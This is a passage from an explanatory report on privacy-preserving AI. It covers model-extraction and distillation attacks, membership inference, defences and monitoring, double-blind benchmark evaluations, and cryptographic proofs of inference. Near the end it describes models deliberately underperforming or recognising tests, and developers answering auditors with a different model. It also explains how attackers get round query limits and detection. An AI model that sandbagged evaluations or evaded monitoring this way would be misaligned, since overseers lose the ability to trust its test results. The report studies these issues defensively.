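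Miller wants a more systematic approach. He reports that the software behind these services has had only one professional audit, which zkSecurity carried out in 2025. It covered dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI both build on. He also knows of no private-inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software (a bug bounty).

Some evidence suggests that professional audits help. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a Meta service that summarises encrypted messages inside TEEs. Before the launch, the auditors found several flaws that undermined the service's privacy, and Meta fixed them all. They warn that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability", which fits the Venice case. Trail of Bits sells audits, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Meta's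 repairs suggest that the flaws were real.

An audit of one version would soon be out of date at a company that releases dozens in a few months. Finding flaws also seems to be only part of the difficulty. Phillips had reported Phala's use of bypass mode, and teemoon had published the warning about NEAR AI's missing password months before the attack. A professional report could be ignored too if nobody at the provider had to act on it. Providers probably need both regular audits and a person with the authority to stop a release until the company has dealt with the findings.

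Large customers can apply some of that pressure. OpenRouter sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November and none afterwards. This was most of Phala's traffic, so losing it must have hurt. OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before it restores zero-data-retention status to any endpoint that lost it, and it is checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. A laboratory with a small account lacks this leverage, but it can still ask a provider to say who last audited the whole service, including the parts outside the TEE, and which findings remain open.

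## Copying a model, or its training data, through its answers

Suppose the two laboratories avoid all the failures described in the last section, so the chip is genuine, the protection is on and nobody else can read the messages. The second laboratory still receives a prediction for every sample it sends, and learns something about the model from each one. No secure computation can prevent this, because the laboratory is meant to receive the predictions. It can keep sending samples until it knows a great deal about the model.

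### Solving for the weights

Suppose a model predicts a material's hardness from two measurements with the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. A customer who does not know the formula sets both measurements to zero and gets 5, which is the constant. Setting only x₁ to 1 gives 8, so its weight is 8 − 5 = 3. Setting only x₂ to 1 gives 3, so its weight is 3 − 5 = −2. The customer has now copied the model exactly with three queries. A model of this form with n weights and a constant takes n + 1 queries, as long as the customer could not have worked out any of the answers from the others.

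Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this idea to commercial services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier that turns such a sum, z, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker reverses the formula with z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.88 means that z is about 2, and then solves the same equations as before. On Amazon's machine-learning service, the team copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (The team had trained the target models itself, in its own accounts.)

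Decision trees sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions and have no such equations. But the probability a tree reports often identifies the path an input took, so the team varied the inputs until it had found all the paths. Copying the larger of two trees on another service, BigML, took 4,013 queries, which cost between about 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices.

Solving equations for a model's weights requires knowing its architecture, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out. Large language models also have far too many weights and layers for anyone to recover every weight this way, but in 2024 researchers recovered one complete layer.

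### The last layer of a language model

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by its last layer, a large table of weights. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores follow a pattern that an attacker can use to work out the table.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and h = 2. Its last layer has two columns, (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2), and every list of scores is a mixture of them. If the internal numbers are 2 and 1, the scores are (2, 1, 5, 1, 8). An attacker who collects scores for many prompts finds that every list after the first two is a mixture of those two, and concludes that h is 2. The first two lists also contain the same information as the two columns, except that the attacker cannot tell how the model mixed them.

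Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The team raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with the most likely token, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

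The team recovered the last layer of a model called ada for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. It also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5, but kept the values secret at OpenAI's request. It estimated that recovering the last layers of those two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The stolen layer was a small part of each model, and the team saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, so the $4 attack on ada did not produce a working copy of the model. The attack mattered mainly because it was the first to recover exact weights from a commercial language model through ordinary queries.

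### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

A developer can approximate a strong model without having its weights or knowing anything about its design, by collecting its answers and training another model to give similar ones. This is called *distillation*, and many companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Copying a model through its answers can take only a few thousand of them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that started with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model, then further trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

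In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies say these six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their model development. At least one detail must be wrong, because the agencies say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list among its targets Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

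Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. For comparison, Google disclosed a campaign against Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind its figures.

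China's Commerce Ministry said the US accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, so the companies' strongest complaints may be about broken contracts and fake accounts.

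People also disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges shows how much the companies collected, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but measuring it would require retraining one of the Chinese models without the answers from American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that abilities gained through distillation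 may not last as companies get better at detecting the practice.

The campaigns also exposed the data of people who had no part in them. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These customers had not agreed to share their text with Anthropic, which could read the requests and found working passwords and similar credentials in some of them.

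A specialised scientific model is probably much easier to distil than Claude. If the second laboratory sends 5,000 samples to the first laboratory's model for legitimate reasons, it ends up with 5,000 labelled examples, which might be enough to train a decent substitute.

### Training data in the answers

Copying a model can also expose its training data. Tramèr and colleagues found that one type of classifier, kernel logistic regression, contains some of its training examples, so extracting the model revealed a lot about individual records.

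Membership inference works without copying the model, because models tend to do better on records they were trained on. Suppose a rival wants to know whether the first laboratory's training data included a certain alloy. The rival trains its own models on similar data, half of them with the alloy and half without. If the models trained with the alloy give its correct class a probability of about 0.97 and the others give about 0.80, an answer of 0.96 from the laboratory's model suggests that the alloy was in the laboratory's training data.

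Large language models are harder targets, partly because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models to test a strong version of the attack on language models with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the attack could tell a text in the training set from one outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker might learn something about a large collection of documents this way, but very little about a single one.

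Models can also *memorise* text and repeat it word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data. In early 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce published books almost in full, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after reproducing a small part of the text.

These results are less worrying for unpublished research, because well-known books appear many times in text from the internet and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. A model would be far less likely to reproduce word for word a mathematician's draft that entered its training data once, although it might still have learned an idea from the draft.

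The risk is greater for small scientific models, which often train on the same few records many times. Oak Ridge's larger network, for example, trained on its small set of images 35 times. Differential privacy, which the Oak Ridge team used, limits membership inference and memorisation but does not stop a customer from copying the model.

### Limiting or altering the answers

The simplest defence is to limit the number of queries. The limit has to be lower than the number an attacker needs, which is hard for a simple model because an honest customer could easily need more queries than that. For example, 201 queries are enough to copy a model with 200 weights and a constant.

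An attacker can get around query limits on a large language model by opening more accounts. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 a day per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent might also reach. Anthropic now requires the users of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Limits should work better between two laboratories with a contract, because the model owner knows who is sending the queries.

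A provider can also make its answers less precise. Suppose the hardness model returns only "hard" for predictions above 10 and "soft" for the rest. The attacker sets x₂ to zero, finds that x₁ = 0 is soft and x₁ = 4 is hard, then tries 2 (hard), 1 (soft) and 1.5 (soft). Each further query halves the remaining range, and after ten of them the attacker knows the dividing point to within 0.004. A few such points reveal the whole boundary between hard and soft. Tramèr and colleagues found that they needed up to 100 times as many queries when probabilities were withheld, but their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

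Carlini and colleagues saw a similar effect. With probabilities, they needed one query for every four scores. Without them, their most efficient method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many. Withholding probabilities makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and at that ratio a $4 attack would still cost only about $60.

Chatbot customers pay for the text, so the provider cannot make it much vaguer. Anthropic instead shows a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning both for training another model and for researchers who want to check how Claude reached an answer.

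Adding random noise to the answers also makes them less accurate for honest customers. If each hardness prediction has a random error of about 1 unit, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about 0.1. The provider can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same question. The attacker then has to ask many different questions and fit a formula to the answers, while honest customers still get the full error in the predictions they use.

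The three US agencies recommend a more selective measure, in which a provider subtly alters its answers when it suspects distillation. This could reduce the value of the stolen data without affecting most customers. But a laboratory that screens 10,000 compounds with nearly identical prompts may look very much like a distiller. If the provider wrongly suspects it, the laboratory will receive slightly false results and may publish them. For scientific work, openly blocking a suspicious account would be much safer, because an innocent customer could then complain.

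### Detecting extraction without reading the queries

Monitoring does less harm to honest customers, but it depends on examining many queries together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like distillation.

The protections described in earlier sections make it harder to detect copying from patterns in the queries. With homomorphic encryption, the server can count the queries but cannot compare their contents. With zero data retention, the provider has already deleted the earlier prompts by the time a pattern appears. Carlini and colleagues noted the same problem with limits that apply across accounts. The provider would have to keep a shared pool of everyone's queries, which is itself a privacy risk.

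Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic initially retained customers' data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the system mentioned earlier, which lets customers keep the records themselves. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of these records, and the customer's own staff investigate any warnings.

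OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version under development, on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software examines related conversations together. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. Consumer ChatGPT plans are not included, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

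Both systems are mainly meant to catch dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and signs of stolen credentials. Neither company says in its announcement that its system looks for model extraction.

Extraction would also fit poorly into Anthropic's design. A bank warned about a rogue employee has good reason to investigate, but a company distilling Claude on purpose would receive the warning about itself and could ignore it. OpenAI's design is better suited to this case because at least the alert's category leaves the customer's control. If "extraction" were a category, OpenAI could suspend the account without reading any prompts.

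To catch a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, the software would have to compare conversations from customers who hold separate keys, and neither announcement explains how it would do this. Careful checks on who may use these services would reduce the problem, since a network of fake accounts would probably not pass them. An attacker could still use a real customer's stolen credentials, which is one reason it helps that Anthropic's system looks for stolen ones.

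The providers also keep information other than the text, because to run and bill a service they have to know which account sent each request, when it arrived and how many tokens it used. Anthropic identified the companies behind the February campaigns partly from internet addresses and information about the requests, and it noticed that some accounts shared payment methods. A campaign of 151 million exchanges would therefore be hard to hide even if the text were secret, but a patient attacker who needs only 5,000 answers could easily go unnoticed.

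The alerts themselves reveal a little about the customer. In a system with eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert would be one of only 32 possible messages. But a series of severe biological alerts from a drug company could still suggest when the company began a sensitive project.

The customer also has to trust the machine on which the monitoring software reads the text. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes using encryption, confidential computing and attestation to control this access. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates among the remaining challenges. Detection software has to change often because attackers adapt quickly. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group. Each change gives the software a new measurement that customers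 or their auditors have to approve.

The two laboratories could use a simpler arrangement, because they know each other and need only one model. They could put a query limit in the attested software, for instance 150 predictions for a model with 200 weights. That is too few to solve for the weights exactly, though it might allow a rough copy. The software could enforce the limit without showing the measurements to anyone. It would have to keep its count where the host could not reset it. Otherwise, the host could restart the machine from an old copy and give the second laboratory another 150 predictions.

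## Testing a secret model on a secret benchmark

Governments and independent institutes also send questions to secret models to test whether they have dangerous abilities or give harmful answers. They usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions and a method of scoring the answers. The evaluator is then the data owner, and the questions are its secret. If the developer sees the questions, they may get into the training data of its next model, which would then score well because it had been trained on them.

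Benchmark data can leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and later work in which leaks raised the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

An evaluator can download an open model's weights and run the test on its own machines. If the model is secret, the evaluator normally sends its questions through the developer's API and trusts the developer not to keep them. The developer could hand over the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

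Both sides also need proof that the agreed model produced the answers. The evaluator needs it because a developer under test would be tempted to substitute a safer or more capable model, whereas a provider cheating paying customers would substitute a cheaper one. The developer wants to avoid a bad score caused by an outdated or badly compressed copy.

### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software with which organisations can run approved code on one another's data without seeing the data. In 2024 it tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the set-up. Anthropic held the model and the institute held the questions, each on its own servers, and the two met in a TEE with an H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. The test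 had four steps:

1. Each side provided a mock version of what it held, with invented contents in the same format.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and submitted it with rules for how it could use the real model and questions.
3. Both organisations read the code, checked the TEE's attestation and signed their approval.
4. The TEE received the model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

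The "secret" model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the "secret" benchmark was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset, so the pilot tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was machine time. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with a secret design would not accept. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect assets that really were confidential.

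In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced two tests of Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI, an independent institute that evaluates AI, ran one test with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry body MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

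This test was harder to set up than the 2024 pilot, in which both sides could read the code before approving it, because some of the code was secret. Google's code for running Gemini is itself a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. OpenMined's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers is on such a list because it cannot send data over a network. The software checks the hidden parts and attests that they call only approved functions.

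The result could still leak secrets. An evaluator's hidden code could use harmless-looking arithmetic to copy some of the model's weights into a long table of "scores", so the developer would also have to limit how much data the result can contain.

Google did not manage to follow the rule, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI agreed to go ahead although nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. The attacks on memory modules showed that whoever owns the building can also tamper with the machine. The arrangement was still clearly better than an ordinary API, which can leak a benchmark because somebody forgot to switch off a log. Here, Google would probably have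 had to break its own protection on purpose for the benchmark to leak.

Trask and colleagues do not publish the model's scores. Their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from their own measurements.

Other evaluators are adopting similar methods. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models on patients' data without exposing either. The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. But a developer still has to agree to a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute, its partner in the 2024 pilot, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

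### Audits that customers can check later

The Gemini tests gave the evaluators a result, but Google's customers could not check that they were using the tested model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that lets customers check this.

The developer loads its model into a TEE, and the auditor loads its questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test and publishes one overall result in a public log, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the questions and the code. When customers later use the model, they connect to another TEE, which loads only weights that match the hash in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited weights and their score.

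Some models are too large for the TEE that runs the audit. An optional first step deals with this by having a TEE make a smaller, quantized version and attest that it came from the original. The developer can then deploy the full model on the strength of the smaller one's audit. This is the weakest part of the design, because the two versions can behave differently. In the team's tests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, while a 16-bit version scored 58.9%. (The two also used different context sizes, which may explain part of the gap.)

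The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The audit costs about 48 times as much as an ordinary test on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but by their own prices that is the ratio for CPUs without a TEE. Most of the cost comes from using CPUs, since the TEE only about doubled the price. The team expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one, but the 2026 measurements of such GPUs suggest less than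 twice as much.

Customers must trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and also runs the cloud. The developer and auditor could repeat the audit on several companies' hardware, so customers could choose which attestation to believe. That would make the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose both the weights and the questions.

### Proving an answer without special hardware

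A zero-knowledge proof can show which model answered without anyone having to trust a chip. The model's owner first publishes a *commitment* to the weights. This short string, similar to a hash, hides the weights but ties the owner to them, because finding different weights that match it is practically impossible. With each answer, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the question.

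To produce the proof, the owner's computer writes the whole calculation as equations. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual method, in which every number becomes a whole number modulo a large prime and the multiplications by weights become ordinary equations. For a nonlinear function, the owner shows that each input and its output appear as a pair in a public table.

If the verifier had to check every equation separately, it would do as much work as the model. It can save most of this work by checking random combinations. Suppose that a layer has two rows of weights, (3, 1) and (2, 5). For the input (1, 2), the outputs are

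3·1 + 1·2 = 5 and 2·1 + 5·2 = 12.

Once the owner has fixed these outputs, the verifier picks two random multipliers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the rows:

2·(3, 1) + 3·(2, 5) = (12, 17).

The combined row gives 12·1 + 17·2 = 46 for the same input. Combining the outputs the same way also gives 46 (2·5 + 3·12). If the owner had claimed 13 instead of 12, the second sum would have been 49. In a layer with 4,096 rows, a single combined row checks all of them, and a false output almost never passes if the multipliers come from a large enough range.

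The verifier does not have the weights, so the owner supplies the combined row and proves that it fits the commitment. But the combined row reveals something about the weights. In this small example, two combined rows with different multipliers would usually be enough to solve for all four weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides such values behind random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system that leaves out this step. It estimates that about 19,000 of the system's proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system is meant for open models.

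In *NanoZK* (2026), the owner publishes a hash of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, then proves each layer separately, so many computers can share the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers, and tests this on models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. An owner that altered one layer out of 80 and had to prove eight chosen at random would escape detection nine times out of ten, but if it had swapped the whole model, it would be caught at the first layer it had to prove.

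The next table shows how long full proofs take. The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025), and those for DeepProve come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Solberg reports the speeds of Sable and of FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that Anthropic published in November 2026.

| Source | System | Model | Text | Hardware | Proving time |
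|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one run of the model | – | 388 s |
| *DiFR* | zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | one run of the model | – | 803 s, plus 986 s for the commitment |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | DeepProve | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) | 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| Solberg | Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | one RTX Pro 6000 | 92.5 s |
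| Solberg | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | one H100 | about 220 s, at 111 tokens per second |

FlashProve's model needs less computation than its size suggests, because each token uses only about 16 billion of its parameters. Even so, proving has become much faster since zkLLM. At 111 tokens per second, proving a benchmark run of 1,000 questions with 500 tokens each would take about 75 minutes on one GPU. Proving is still much slower than running the model, and a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

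The two newest systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and if the owner cuts a reply short, the rest still passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point where the reply ends. (Solberg built Sable and so has a reason to stress these differences, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a protocol whose correctness Anthropic proved in Lean.)

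A start-up called Attestable is trying to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and that it labels its results as alpha.

None of these proofs hides the questions from the model's owner, so after a test the evaluator should assume the owner knows the benchmark. A proof could still be enough for an institute that writes new questions for every test, but one that wants to reuse its questions for years also needs a TEE or encryption.

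### Cheaper checks and the trouble with rounding

Other checks can catch a substituted model with much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a spot check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values from a run, a step that took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. It then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, and the verifier recalculates only those. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. A single check can miss cheating, so the method relies on many checks, and each one discloses a few more weights.

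*TOPLOC* instead makes a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. A verifier with its own copy of the model runs the same text through it and compares fingerprints. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

An ordinary hash would not work as a fingerprint, because two honest computers rarely get exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and even the same GPU may change the order when it serves more customers at once. These tiny differences would completely change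 a hash. They can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

TOPLOC's fingerprint therefore tolerates small differences, but any tolerance also leaves room for small dishonest changes. If the same model's results differ by up to 1% between two GPUs, and a slightly compressed model's results differ from the original's by 0.8%, a check that accepts both GPUs will also accept the compressed model.

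Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by using only whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result in any order, but this means they prove the behaviour of a slightly different model. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The loss in exam scores was much smaller, at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU for two newer Qwen models. For the proof to apply to the model customers use, the developer would still have to offer them the whole-number version.

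Statistical tests need only the text of the provider's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send a fraction of requests to another model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate changes, such as a setting that makes word choice more random, make all the answers more or less surprising together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd under any setting. Other tests that had to allow for the same legitimate changes could not detect from 200 requests that 10% had gone to another model.

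These tests are useful for checking resellers of open models but poorly suited to a secret model. Measuring surprise requires the advertised model's probabilities, and comparing TOPLOC fingerprints requires its weights. An auditor who has neither can study only the answers, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that such methods are often not robust against realistic substitution. Cai and colleagues say a good audit must keep working when the provider takes countermeasures. The simplest countermeasure for a developer that recognises the auditor's requests is to answer those with the advertised model and all others with a different one.

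### From the tested model to the deployed one

An attestation or a proof covers only one run of one set of weights. It would still be valid if the developer deployed different weights the next day. The log in *Attestable Audits* protects only customers who connect through a TEE and check the hash. With zero-knowledge proofs, customers would also need proofs for later answers, or at least for a random sample of them, checked against the commitment from the test.

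The same weights can behave differently in different products. A developer can change the hidden instructions that come before every conversation, remove a filter or connect the model to new tools. An audit covers the instructions, filters and tools only if the hashes include them.

The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which language models deliberately did worse in evaluations. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but a model might still identify a series of questions about weapons as a safety test. A developer that uses a TEE only for tests could also add a line to its hidden code telling the model that it is being tested, and an evaluator who had accepted that code without reading it would not know.

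Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation might help with very capable models, because if a model tried to change its own weights or the test software, the hash would no longer match the expected one and the test would stop. The break-in at NEAR AI casts doubt on this, because the attacker's code did not change the measurement. The test software would need a separate, continuous check.

A benchmark can easily miss rare behaviour, however well it protects the questions and the weights. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding a dangerous answer.

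## Why researchers and companies are slow to adopt these protections

Even protected hardware (TEEs), the cheapest of these protections to run, is rare. According to Miller's figures, TEE companies handle at most 0.5% of the tokens processed by the reseller OpenRouter. The share across the industry could be higher, because this figure leaves out Apple and others that run their own services, and customers with valuable secrets may avoid resellers.

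Public bodies give broadly similar explanations for slow adoption. Greenberg, in a news report on a cost-benefit tool from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), attributes low uptake to organisations' difficulty in judging the costs and benefits of the newer methods. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) reports that developers still find it hard to balance usefulness, efficiency and ease of use, even when they combine several methods. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that most applications are small and narrow, and blames high costs, too few experts and doubts about what regulators will accept.

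The ICO and the OECD do not sell these technologies, so they have little reason to overstate or understate the barriers. But a list of barriers does not show which ones stop a project, and individual projects are better evidence of that.

### What two national laboratories wanted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and verifies their activities. It increasingly relies on data analysis, but the companies that run the facilities often regard their data as secret. In work for Oak Ridge, Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2020) examined how the agency could analyse process models and raw sensor readings without seeing them, in *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*. With MPC or a zero-knowledge proof, the agency might learn only a single answer, such as whether the amounts of material entering and leaving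 a plant agree.

Inspection is harder than classifying neutron-scattering images because a facility under inspection might cheat, whereas a drug company that sends images to Oak Ridge wants a correct label and has no reason to cheat. Martindale and colleagues warn that protocols that withstand cheating can be slower still. Even those protocols don't stop a facility from submitting false data, so the agency would also need sensors that the facility's staff could not tamper with.

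Outside experts can cheaply examine data from reactor parts for signs of damage, but the data may be proprietary. In 2022, Argonne National Laboratory's *Homomorphic Encryption for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applications* explored encrypting the data with CKKS and first tested the approach on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

One encrypted prediction took 295.3 seconds, about 150,000 times as long as the 0.002 seconds an unencrypted one took. Encrypting ten images increased their size from 68.4 kilobytes to 2.45 gigabytes. Replacing ReLU with a polynomial lowered the network's accuracy from 83.8% to 76.1%, although the test set had only 100 images, so the difference is about eight images.

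Oak Ridge's neutron-scattering service, also from 2022, got further, but its team tested it on the laboratory's own measurements, not a customer's. The US Department of Energy, which funds both laboratories, was still paying for groundwork in 2026. It and the National Science Foundation fund a research network on these technologies, which held a workshop in Washington in June. According to FPF (2026), the privacy organisation that ran it, participants discussed the infrastructure and evaluation methods needed to use AI on sensitive data. Those topics suggest people in the field still consider the basic tools unfinished.

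### Computing cost

Argonne's 295 seconds would be a reasonable wait for a prediction about one very valuable sample. Huang and colleagues used a price of roughly $0.001 per second for a cloud computer with one GPU, so a prediction that took 295 seconds would cost about 30 cents. But 10,000 predictions would cost almost $3,000 and keep the machine busy for 34 days, so the time and expense would matter much more to a laboratory that screens many compounds than to one that needs a single prediction.

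Memory can be a barrier too. Huang and colleagues found that homomorphic encryption needs tens of gigabytes of GPU memory, and that some layers of their larger models did not fit on their GPU. They expect hardware progress to favour encryption over MPC, because processors usually improve faster than networks.

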